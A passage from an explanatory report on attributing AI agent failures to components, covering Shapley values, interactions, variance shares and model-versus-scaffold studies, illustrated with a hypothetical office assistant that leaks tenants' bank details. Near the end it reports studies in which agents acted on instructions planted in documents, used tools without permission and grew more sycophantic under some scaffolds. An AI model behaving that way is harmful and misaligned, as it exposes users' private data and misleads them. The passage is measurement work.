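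The sign reversals are uncertain for the same reason. Liu compared what a component adds to a smaller set and to a larger one in 325 cases. In 18 of the 20 cases where the difference most favored the larger set, the component hurt the smaller set and helped the larger one. None of the 20 differences was individually significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The data are too limited to rule out the model without interactions, in which structured reasoning has a single effect of about +0.01 and both the loss of 0.067 and the gain of 0.068 are noise.

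Liu also argues that developers cannot find the best combination by adding one component at a time. On a set of arithmetic problems, the agent with only tools solved 22%, and the best agent, with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, solved 43%. According to Liu, a step-by-step search would stop at tools because adding any other single component makes the agent worse. But Liu's results also show that tools with reflection solved 33%, so a step-by-step search could have reached the best agent by adding reflection and then structured reasoning.

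### Combinations in machine-learning agents

*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested agents that enter data-science competitions. Its 16 configurations include every combination of memory, planning and splitting the work among several agents, with retrieval and ten rounds of revision always on in those combinations. They don't cover every combination of all five components. With only retrieval and revision on, the agent reached medal standard in 52.4% of 75 past competitions.

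Splitting the work lowered this rate by 8.3 points. Memory raised it by 1.4 and planning by 0.7, but both gains could be due to chance. The effect of each pair was roughly the sum of its components' separate effects. All three together lowered the rate by 9.6 points, compared with the 6.2 that their separate effects would predict. The study calls the extra loss of 3.4 points negative synergy (p = 0.008). Small departures from additivity in the three pairs account for 2.2 points of this extra loss, so only 1.2 points require all three components.

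The apparent synergy of 3.4 points may not be real. The review copy of the paper lists the same settings for the agent with all three additions and for another labelled "all components", yet their medal rates are 43.1% and 38.7%. Unless the two agents differed in some unlisted way, results for the same agent can vary by more than 3.4 points. Variation of that size could not explain the effect of revision, since allowing only one attempt lowered the medal rate from 52.4% to 18.7%. Retrieval's effect, 11.2 points, was also larger than this variation, but the researchers removed retrieval only from the baseline agent, so its effect in agents with memory or planning is unknown.

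## Dividing the risk with Shapley values

Memory, retrieval and tools add 18 points to the office assistant's failure rate, and 14 of those points arise only from combinations of components. A developer who wants one number per component, summing to 18, needs a rule for dividing the 14. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of the extra profit they add to each possible group of colleagues. For an agent, components replace employees and the failure rate replaces profit.

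### Averaging over every order

Suppose the engineers start with the bare assistant, which has a failure rate of 2%, and add its components one at a time. Adding memory raises the rate to 4%, then retrieval raises it to 6% and tools to 20%. In this order, memory adds 2 percentage points, retrieval 2 and tools 14. Other orders give different figures, so the Shapley value averages each component's contribution over all six orders.

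| Order | Memory adds | Retrieval adds | Tools add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, retrieval, tools | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Memory, tools, retrieval | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Retrieval, memory, tools | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Retrieval, tools, memory | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| Tools, memory, retrieval | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Tools, retrieval, memory | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **8** | **3** | **7** |

Every order starts at 2% and ends at 20%, so every row sums to 18 points, and so do the averages. The other 2 points of the full assistant's 20% come from the bare agent.

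With n components, the Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that excludes i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. With three components, it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 when S contains one of them. For memory, the formula gives

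(4 − 2)/3 + (6 − 3)/6 + (14 − 3)/6 + (20 − 5)/3 = 8 points

Memory's main effect of 7.75 points is the equally weighted average of the same four differences. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value, and the components' Banzhaf values need not add up to the total.

The Shapley value can also be calculated from the interactions in the factorial table, because it splits each one equally among the components involved.

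| Term | Points | Memory | Retrieval | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory and retrieval | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Memory and tools | 9 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Retrieval and tools | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** | **8** | **3** | **7** |

For two components, A and B, the formula reduces to

φ_A = [v(A) − v(∅) + v(AB) − v(B)] / 2

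Dividing this by the total risk, v(AB), gives the equal-split formula that Luo, Deng and colleagues applied to smoking and asbestos. They assumed that neither exposure ever prevents cancer, which let them interpret the result as average responsibility across patients. The Shapley value can be calculated without that assumption, but it then only divides a difference between failure rates.

### The four axioms

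The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions below, which game theorists call axioms. N is the set of all components.

| Axiom | In symbols | Meaning for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Σ φᵢ = v(N) − v(∅) | The shares sum to the increase over the bare agent. |
| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ | Two components that always raise the failure rate equally get equal shares. |
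| Null player | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0 | A component that never changes the failure rate gets no share, even if it was on in every failed run. |
| Additivity | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) | Shares of two separate kinds of failure add up to the shares of both together. |

Additivity is the most disputed of the four. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) examine the use of Shapley values to explain a model's predictions. They quote a game theory textbook's description of additivity as "not nearly so innocent as the other two" and argue that the sum of two games has no clear meaning.

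Without additivity, the engineers could use a rule that gives nothing to components that have no effect and divides the risk equally among the others. Memory, retrieval and tools would then get 6 points each. But these shares could change if the engineers sorted the leaks into kinds and divided each kind separately. Suppose the 2 points that memory adds by itself were one kind of leak and the other 16 points were another. Memory would get all of the first kind and a third of the second, or 7.3 points, instead of the 6 it gets when the engineers count all leaks together. Additivity rules out such discrepancies. The rates of the two kinds also add up to the overall leak rate, as long as no run counts as both.

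*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) replaces additivity with a monotonicity condition, under which a component's share must not fall if a change never lowers what that component adds to any combination. The Shapley value is also the only method that satisfies this condition together with a correct baseline, shares that sum to the total and equal treatment of components.

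### Shapley values in studies of agents

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, used Shapley values to decide which parts of an agent should get a stronger model. They tested their method, ShapleyFlow, on CapaBench, their collection of more than 1,500 tasks. Their agent has four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, which all start on a small Llama model. The components in the Shapley calculation are upgrades to these modules, so a module is "on" when a stronger model runs it and "off" when the small one does. They tested all 16 combinations for each of nine stronger models.

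With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgrading all four modules raised success on 250 algebra problems from 21.6% to 84.4%. The success rates for the 16 combinations give the following effects, in percentage points.

| Module | Upgraded alone | Upgraded last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | +37.2 | +42.8 | +39.8 |
| Reasoning | +16.4 | +19.6 | +17.7 |
| Reflection | 0.0 | +6.4 | +3.1 |
| Planning | −3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |

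Upgrading planning seems harmful if done first and helpful if done last. Planning's Shapley value has a margin of error of about 3 points if the settings are independent, so the true value could be zero. The shares also depend heavily on the task. On operating-system tasks, the same model's Shapley values were 45.8 points for reasoning and 7.1 for action.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) calculated Shapley values for individual tools. It valued each set of tools by how closely the agent's answer with that set resembled its answer with every tool available. For a calculation such as (5+6)*3, the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98 across three runs. In another test, the tool that a question called for scored 0.53 on average, and irrelevant tools averaged 0.07. These scores measure how much each tool influenced the answer, not whether the answer was right.

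On the questions that required several articles, Liu calculated Shapley values of +0.177 for tools, +0.028 for structured reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. A negative value means that the component lowered the score on average. Planning's 95% interval ran from −0.055 to −0.003. All 32 scores behind these values came from single runs, but planning also lowered the score in ten-run averages, by 0.011 when added to tools alone, by 0.034 when added to tools and structured reasoning, and by 0.050 when added to those two and reflection.

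Negative values make percentages hard to interpret, so points are clearer when some components help and others harm. Liu reports that tools capture 70% of the total, but that total is the sum of the five absolute values. The gain from the bare agent to the full one is about 0.163, and tools account for roughly 109% of it.

A developer who only needs a ranking may not need to test every combination. Lu and colleagues compared leave-one-out effects with Shapley values in teams of agents and found average rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how they altered the agents. *Agent That Matters*, a study with a nearly identical title, also found leave-one-out a reliable substitute for Shapley values in MetaGPT, a hierarchical team of programming agents. That team depended heavily on its product manager, while its QA engineer added little or even did harm.

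Part of this agreement comes from agents that a team cannot work without. When Lu and colleagues included the essential agent in every combination, the correlation among the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.50 on office tasks where two agents had the same role, because removing one of them made almost no difference.

The same problem can occur within an agent's memory. In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider two harmful notes that each cause the same error. Both have a leave-one-out effect of zero, but the Shapley value attributes half the harm to each. Their method uses leave-one-out effects to screen the notes and Shapley values to choose which to hide. It recovered 82.3% of tasks, 25.5 percentage points more than leave-one-out alone.

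### When the outcome is harm

Most of these studies measure task success. The formula works equally well with a failure rate, but a component's share of the success can differ greatly from its share of the harm. In an example from Moehle and colleagues, two features of an investment process together add 6 points of return, 2.2 of risk and 41 of turnover. The first feature accounts for 5 points of the return, but only 1.25 of the risk and 16.5 of the turnover. A developer who wants to attribute leaks therefore has to calculate shares from leak rates rather than reuse those calculated from success rates.

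Lu and colleagues found a similar difference in a team of medical agents, though they used leave-one-out effects. They replaced the language model behind one agent at a time and measured diagnostic accuracy and ethical reasoning. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but improved the ethics score more than any other replacement. The agents ranked in almost opposite order on the two measures.

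AgentSHAP measures similarity to the full agent's answer, and this measure is especially unsuitable for harm. If the full office assistant leaks a bank statement, the tools that help it reproduce the leak will score highly. To attribute the harm, Horovicz's method would need a judge that scores leaks.

Agents that cannot run also need different treatment. Some studies give them a success score of zero, and Lu and colleagues warn that this can confuse a part's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. An agent that cannot run also leaks nothing, so recording its failure rate as zero would make indispensable parts look dangerous. Suppose the engineers treated the loop, which the assistant cannot run without, as a fourth component and recorded a 0% failure rate for every combination that lacked it. The loop would get 8.4 of the full assistant's 20 points, more than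 memory (5.1) or tools (4.6).

### Cost and error

An exact calculation requires the failure rate for all 2ⁿ combinations of n components. With 1,000 emails per combination, three components require 8,000 runs and ten require more than a million.

The usual way to save runs is to sample orders. The engineers draw a random order, add the components one at a time, record how much each one adds, and repeat. With n components, each order needs n + 1 settings, and the recorded amounts always sum to the correct total. The engineers can draw a new order for each email, because the shares for individual emails average to the shares for all of them. Ten components and 1,000 emails would then take 11,000 runs. For the office assistant, this method would take 4,000 runs. If failures in different settings are independent, it would estimate memory's share to within about 2.2 points.

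Moehle and colleagues also sampled single additions instead of whole orders. For each component, the engineers would randomly draw how many of the others are on, with every number equally likely, and then draw which ones. In a test with ten features, this gave smaller errors for the same number of settings, but the shares had to be rescaled to sum to the total. AgentSHAP samples a fixed proportion of the combinations, which reduces the number of runs less. Sampling half of them takes about 130 runs for 8 tools, but more than 500,000 for 20.

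Yang, Sun and colleagues give a limit on the error from sampling orders. For K components and L orders, with failure rates written as fractions, the probability that any share is off by ε or more is at most

2K × exp(−Lε²/2)

For ten components, sampling about 4,800 orders guarantees with 95% probability that every share is within 5 points of the value that all possible orders would give. The guarantee covers the worst case, so fewer orders will often be enough. Sampling more orders cannot correct errors in the measured failure rates, which the guarantee treats as exact.

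The engineers at the letting office used all six orders, so their shares have no error from sampling orders. With 1,000 independent emails in each setting, the margins are still 1.2 points for memory and tools and 1.3 for retrieval. With 100 emails, memory's margin would be about 3.7 points. Memory's share is 1 point larger than that of tools, with a margin of 1.3, so the engineers cannot tell which is larger. More repetitions of the full assistant would not help, because the difference depends only on the four settings in which exactly one of memory and tools is on.

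Sampling can look more accurate in tests than an engineer should expect in practice. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) attributed the risk of events such as market crashes to 20 recorded actions in a simulation. They compared sampled and exact values using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of values are in the same proportions. The similarity averaged between 0.66 and 0.98 with 10 samples and was typically above 0.99 with 1,000. But they either replayed each action or replaced it with a prepared safe one, so the language models did not act again. Rerunning an agent in every setting adds variation that this test leaves out.

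Asking a language model what would happen without a component takes even less computation, but the answers are unreliable. On a planning task based on Minecraft, Lu and colleagues found that these predictions disagreed with real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the team failed.

### Splitting joint effects equally

No experiment shows that half of the 9 points from memory and tools together belongs to memory. Memory's share could be anywhere from 2 points (its effect when added alone) to 15 (its leave-one-out effect), depending on how the engineers divide the interactions.

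Kumar and colleagues use an example about beetles to argue that people often want a different kind of explanation. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to explain its wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. The Shapley value partly reflects this preference by giving temperature two thirds of the credit, but it still gives each mutation a sixth, even though removing either one alone would change nothing.

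An equal split is reasonable when someone must divide a total and has no reason to favour one component, such as when several teams share the cost of an incident. Otherwise, a developer can report the interactions separately. Lee and Wu did this for oesophageal cancer, attributing 25.1% of deaths to pairs of risk factors and 7.6% to larger combinations. A similar report for the office assistant would list every interaction, including the 9 points for memory and tools together, so readers could see that 6 of memory's 8 points depend on the equal split.

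### How the list of components changes the shares

Suppose the office stores its notes in two identical copies, either of which is enough, and the engineers list each copy as a component. The assistant behaves exactly as before, but the two copies together now get 5.8 points instead of 8, while tools rise from 7 to 8.75. If the engineers instead split memory into a part that saves notes and a part that searches them, each useless without the other, the two parts together get 10.2 points and tools get 5.25.

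Kumar and colleagues make the same point about prediction models, where counting a duplicate input separately can change the shares of all the inputs. One remedy is the Owen value, which Lu and colleagues include in their comparison. It divides the total among groups of components first and then within each group. If both copies belonged to a memory group, the group would get 8 points, as before. But the engineers would still have to justify their groups.

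Treating a component as fixed also changes the result. With retrieval always on, memory gets 9 points, or 45% of the full assistant's failures. When retrieval is one of the components, memory gets 8 points, or 40%.

The baseline matters just as much. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the Shapley formula, though unique, can give different answers because researchers can switch an input off in different ways. In one of their examples, a model uses only y, but in the case they want to explain, x and y both have a value that occurs nowhere else in the data. If researchers estimate the effect of knowing x from the data, x gets half the credit because it reveals y, but it gets none if they replace x with a baseline value and keep everything else the same.

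Engineers who estimate v(S) from logs could make the same mistake because of confounding. An experiment avoids the confounding, but engineers still have to choose what "off" means. According to Kumar and colleagues, *The Explanation Game* (2019) makes this choice explicit by explaining why a model gave one result rather than the result for a chosen reference case.

Yang, Huang and colleagues checked how much their baseline mattered by replacing the small Llama model with GPT-3.5-Turbo on the robot coordination tasks. The Shapley values changed, but 85% of pairs of stronger models kept the same order, though only 72% did for planning. This supports using the values to choose a model for a given module, but doesn't show that the modules' shares of the total stayed the same.

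### Combinations that nobody would deploy

The average includes every combination, even those the office would never use. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that Shapley values mislead people about prediction models partly because they count sets of inputs that should not be allowed. Kumar and colleagues say that some methods also test models on impossible inputs, such as two numbers listed with the wrong product.

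An agent without memory is at least a real program that engineers can run, so it has an actual failure rate, but it is unclear whether that rate should affect memory's share. Suppose the office would never use tools without memory. Only three of the six orders add memory before tools, and averaging over those gives memory 2.3 points, tools 12.7 and retrieval 3. Tools get most of the joint effect because they always come after memory. Restricting the orders therefore replaces one convention with another, and the engineers would need a reason beyond convenience to do it. Knowing that one component feeds another might be such a reason.

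### A share is not the effect of removal

Memory's share is 8 points, but removing it from the full assistant prevents 15. Memory's share is a weighted average of four differences, and the 15 is one of them, with a weight of one third. A developer deciding whether to remove memory should use the leave-one-out effect, which is the full 15 points. Removing memory also changes the other shares. Without memory, tools and retrieval together add only 3 points to the bare agent, and each gets 1.5, so the share for tools falls from 7 points to 1.5.

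Shapley values are also an imperfect guide to improving an agent. Yang, Huang and colleagues chose the model with the highest Shapley value for each module and combined those models in one agent. On mathematics, this agent solved 83.8% of problems, while an agent that used Qwen2.5-32B for every module solved 86.6%. Each module's value came from agents that mixed one stronger model with the small Llama model, so it did not measure how well different stronger models would work together. The combined agent still beat every single-model agent on four of the other six kinds of task.

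Lu and colleagues tested whether the effects of removing agents can show a developer which agents' prompts to improve. When they chose one agent by its Shapley value under removal and improved its prompt, the average success rate was 44.2%. It was 49.1% when they calculated the Shapley values from the effects of the improved prompts, and 48.0% when they calculated leave-one-out effects in the same way. Measuring the effects of the planned change therefore raised the success rate more than averaging over every combination of agents did.

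## Separating the base model from the system around it

The Shapley values for the office assistant assign no points to its base model because that model was running in all eight settings. The engineers can only swap it for another model, so the share they attribute to it depends on which replacement they choose.

### Comparing with a reference model

Suppose the engineers test a second model as a reference, both bare and in the full assistant, on 1,000 emails in each setting.

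| | Bare | Full assistant | Added by memory, retrieval and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 2% | 20% | 18 points |
| Reference model | 1% | 8% | 7 points |
| Difference | 1 point | 12 points | 11 points |

One way to calculate the present model's share is to divide its bare failure rate by the full assistant's, which gives 2/20, or 10%. That 10% of the risk would remain if the office removed memory, retrieval and tools. It also includes any failures due to the loop and the instructions.

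Using the reference model as the baseline instead gives (20 − 8)/20, or 60%. This is the share of the risk that would disappear if the office switched to the reference model and kept everything else the same, so it is the figure the office needs when choosing between the two models.

The interaction between the model and the three components is

(20 − 8) − (2 − 1) = 11 points

with a margin of about 3.2 points. It shows how far a test of the bare models would underestimate the benefit of the swap. Such a test would suggest a gain of 1 point, but the full assistant would gain 12. On a ratio scale the two models look more alike, because the components multiply the failure rate by 10 for the present model and by 8 for the reference model.

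Removing the components would prevent 90% of the failures and changing the model would prevent 60%, so these two fractions count many failures twice. The engineers could instead calculate Shapley values, treating the present model as "on" and the reference model as "off". This would attribute 6.5 of the 20 points to the model and 12.5 to the components. The remaining point is the reference model's failure rate without the components. The present model's share would be 32.5%, but only because the Shapley value splits the 11-point interaction equally.

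A different reference model would change the result again. If the reference model fails on 18% of emails in the full assistant, the present model's share is 10%. If the reference is a cheaper model that fails on 25%, the present model's share is −25%, which means it prevents failures. The most useful reference is usually the model the office would otherwise use.

### Several models in several scaffolds

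With only one reference model, the engineers can't tell whether a 12-point difference is typical. A crossed design uses several models and several scaffolds, and runs every model in every scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) used this design for medical tasks such as calculating risk scores and finding facts in long patient histories. It ran five open models in five scaffolds, including OpenClaw, Codex and Claude Code. Each model-scaffold pair attempted 107 tasks three times, for a total of 8,025 runs.

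For each type of task, they wrote the average score of model m in scaffold h on repetition r as

y(m, h, r) = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, αₘ is the difference between the model's average and μ, and βₕ is the same difference for the scaffold. The interaction γₘₕ is what remains of a pair's average after subtracting those three terms, and ε is the difference between one repetition's score and the pair's average. When every pair has the same number of repetitions, the squares of α, β, γ and ε, summed over all the scores, add up to the total variation, so each of the four has a share of the variance.

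The four failure rates in the office example average 7.75%. The two models' averages lie 3.25 points above and below this, and the averages for the bare and full assistants lie 6.25 points above and below. The interaction shifts each rate up or down by another 2.75 points. Squaring these three deviations and dividing each by their sum attributes 18.5% of the variance to the model, 68.3% to the components and 13.2% to the interaction. Because the engineers measured each rate only once, they can't separate run-to-run noise from these three shares.

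Averaged over four types of medical task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%. For questions about patient histories, however, the scaffold accounted for 25% and its interaction with the model for another 15%. For workflows with clinical data, where agents rarely succeeded, run-to-run variation accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

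All these figures describe task success, and the scaffolds differed mainly in whether the agent produced an answer. Wang and colleagues compared scaffolds on the calculations and the patient histories. For a given model, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On questions the model answered in every scaffold, average scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale. The same scaffolds could rank differently in a study of leaks, since an unfinished reply may leak nothing.

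The choice of models also affects the shares. On the patient histories, the variance between scaffolds was 0.64 times the variance between models with all five models included, but 1.45 times with only the three models in the main results. Leaving out two models therefore reversed which mattered more, even though the scaffolds and questions stayed the same.

The office example is just as sensitive. If the reference model failed on 2% of emails on its own and 18% in the full assistant, the model's share of the variance would fall from 18.5% to 0.3%, even though the current assistant's risk would be unchanged.

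### A small share of variance, a large effect

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models in four configurations and scored 60,112 answers. In one configuration, the model answered directly. The others were ReAct, which lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools; a critic setup, in which another copy of the model reviews the answer; and map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, refusing the wrong requests, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion.

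The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance, the model 1.5%, and the scaffold and its interaction with the model 0.5% each. Gringras warns against concluding from these figures that scaffolds hardly affect safety.

The shares are so small partly because the calculation uses individual answers, each either safe or unsafe. Of the variation in these answers, 77.6% is within combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, partly because some questions are harder than others. Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks first, which removed much of this variation, so their 12% for the scaffold is not comparable with the 0.5%.

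The same calculation makes the office assistant's memory look unimportant. Suppose the engineers pool 1,000 runs with memory, of which 20% fail, and 1,000 without it, of which 5% fail. The overall failure rate is 12.5%, so the variance of individual outcomes is 0.125 × 0.875, or 0.109. The rates with and without memory each differ from the average by 7.5 percentage points, so the variance due to memory is 0.075², or 0.0056. Memory therefore explains about 5% of the total variance, even though removing it would prevent 75% of the full assistant's failures.

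A factor's share of variance measures how much of the spread in outcomes across the tested versions is associated with that factor. Because it is calculated from squared differences, it doesn't show whether the factor helped or harmed. It also leaves out the effect of anything the versions have in common. If engineers compared four scaffolds with the same leaky memory, that memory would explain none of the variance, however many leaks it caused.

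Averages also hid large effects in opposite directions. The table gives the percentage of non-sycophantic answers to the sycophancy questions for five models. The sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, had no usable data on this benchmark.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
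| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

The average change was only 0.4 points, but map-reduce made Opus 4.6 much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less. The difference between the two models fell from 38.0 points to 2.4. A tester who used Llama 4 as the reference model for Opus 4.6 would find that the choice of model mattered a great deal with direct questions and very little with map-reduce.

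### When the scaffold changes the test

Across all four benchmarks, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. ReAct and the critic each lowered it by only 0.8 points. But part of the drop with map-reduce came from a change in the test itself.

Three of the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions. In map-reduce, the model first wrote sub-questions, then answered them in separate calls that did not include the original question. Gringras searched a sample of the calls for signs of answer options, such as letters in brackets, and found them in 75 of the 150 requests to split a question but only 8 of the 423 requests to answer a sub-question. The call that combined the results included the options again, but by then the model had done most of its work on open-ended questions.

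Question format can change a score considerably. In a separate experiment with matched questions, scores were higher on the open-ended versions than on the multiple-choice versions, by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 points for sycophancy. The two formats required different scoring methods, which may account for part of these gaps.

To test whether the missing options mattered, Gringras put them back into every sub-question, along with an instruction to consider them. On 200 questions about bias and misconceptions, this recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The estimates are imprecise (the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%), and the added instruction may have contributed to the recovery. Still, for most of the models, much of the apparent loss of safety seems to have come from a test that no longer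 worked as intended, and may not occur when people ask the same agent ordinary questions.

This experiment did not cover sycophancy, and missing options don't readily explain Opus 4.6's sycophancy results, because open-ended questions made it less sycophantic in the matched experiment while map-reduce made it more so. An exploratory analysis suggests that the content of the sub-questions may have contributed. When they mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, only 18.7% of Opus 4.6's final answers were not sycophantic, compared with 46.0% when they did not. Opus 4.6 included such details for half of the questions and Llama 4 for a quarter. This correlation may not be causal, since the questions that lead a model to repeat the user's opinions may also be those where it is most inclined to agree.

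The wording of a scaffold's instructions also affects accuracy. Gringras tested four-call chains that differed only in how strongly they told the model to check for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points for every model. With the most aggressive version, accuracy fell by 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) to 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). Models more often answered that they could not tell, even when the passage contained the answer.

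The measured effect of map-reduce is therefore specific to one program and its prompts. On 50 bias questions with DeepSeek V3.2, Gringras's version lowered accuracy by 28 points. A version built with the LangChain framework, which includes the original question in every call, lowered it by 4 points.

### Leaderboards where models and scaffolds rarely overlap

A team usually chooses a model and a scaffold together and submits one score to a leaderboard. Most public results therefore do not come from crossed designs, in which each model is run with each scaffold. If neither the model nor the scaffold appears in another entry, nobody can tell from the leaderboard which of them produced the score.

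*Model or Scaffold* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. In its statistical model, the log-odds that an agent solves a task equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. The agent's ability is the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and an effect specific to that combination of the two. Because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, Bulut repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models.

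| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 that overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

Bulut considers the 38% hard to trust. For most of the 166 runs, the division between model and scaffold comes from the statistical model's assumptions rather than the data. The 14% is more credible, but it is based on only 10 models and 10 scaffolds. Its interval runs from 2% to 39%, which includes the 38%.

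The two analyses also cover different agents. From the full set to the overlapping runs, the estimated variance due to scaffolds fell from 1.19 to 0.85, while the variance due to models tripled from 1.66 to 5.11. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share would still have been about 30%. So the 10 overlapping models probably differ more in ability than the full set does, and the drop in the scaffold's share from 38% to 14% is not due only to removing an error.

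Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, provides stronger evidence that models matter more than scaffolds on leaderboards of this kind. More than half of the models on its leaderboard appeared in several scaffolds, and the interval for the scaffold's share runs from 4% to 14%.

Effects specific to a model-scaffold pair are small on average but can be large in individual cases. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with a scaffold from the company EPAM. GPT-4o solved only 26% with the same scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% with two others. The pair effect also includes run-to-run noise and differences that the leaderboard doesn't record, such as the scaffold's version or the number of attempts. Bulut does not interpret any of the effects as causal, because teams choose models and scaffolds to suit each other.

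A leaderboard can rank complete agents reliably without ranking their base models reliably. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how consistent the rankings on nine benchmarks would be under similar conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for pairs of model and scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone.

Testing more tasks does little to help if the benchmark has few scaffolds. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking cannot exceed

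V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction)/k]

where V is variance and k is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.89 with eight. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark with two scaffolds, unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Hardy and colleagues also advise estimating reliability again whenever the set of competing models changes, because closely matched models are harder to rank.

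The letting office can still compare two models in its own assistant. It needs to test them in other scaffolds only if it wants to know which model is safer in general.

### When changing the scaffold matters more

*DeltaScience* (2026) seems to contradict the leaderboard results. It tested 11 pairs of model and scaffold on 65 research tasks, five times each, and scored the results from 0 to 100. Moving the model HY4 from the CodeBuddy scaffold to the DSH scaffold raised its score by 11.0 points (interval 6.7 to 15.4). Changing the model within a scaffold made less difference. HY4 scored 6.0 points more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in DSH, and 5.1 more than its smaller relative HY4 Flash in CodeBuddy.

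About 2 points of the 11.0-point gap come from 11 tasks that involved planning chemical syntheses with specialist tools. HY4 scored zero on all of them in CodeBuddy and averaged 12.7 in DSH. CodeBuddy also ran out of time more often, but a gap of 8.6 points remained after the researchers excluded those runs, so the scaffold seems to have affected the quality of the work too.

This is good evidence that the choice between these two scaffolds matters for HY4, but weak evidence that scaffolds matter more than models in general, because it includes only one change of scaffold and the models it compares are fairly close in ability. The best model-scaffold pair, GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, scored 34.0 points more than HY4 in CodeBuddy, but both the model and the scaffold differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. *DeltaScience* attributes 15.9% of the variance in scores to the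 choice of pair, but it tested only 11 of the 80 possible pairs, too few to reliably divide that 15.9% between model and scaffold.

The studies of coding, medicine and research tasks all measured success. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues measured security failures, such as using a tool without permission or acting on instructions planted in a document. They ran the same base model in eight agent frameworks and tested them with 14 kinds of attack. The average failure rate ranged from 29% in LangGraph to 51% in AutoGPT. Each average covers only the attacks that apply to that framework, so the frameworks did not all face the same attacks.

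Some of the difference between frameworks probably comes from particular components. When Puppala and colleagues stopped two of the agents from writing to persistent memory, failures from poisoned documents and manipulated plans fell by up to 35%. The main test used only one model, so the study can't show whether the framework matters more than the model. In a smaller check with another model, the failure rates changed but the differences between frameworks stayed similar.

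## Tracing a failure when one component feeds another

Suppose the office assistant looks up a tenant's email address on Monday, and the contacts tool returns an old one that now belongs to somebody else. The assistant saves the address in its notes, and on Thursday it sends the tenant's bank details to that address. The tool and memory both contributed to the leak, but not independently, because the wrong note would not exist without the tool's error. Switching the two components on and off shows how much they matter, but not how an error passes from one to the other.

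### Total, direct and indirect effects

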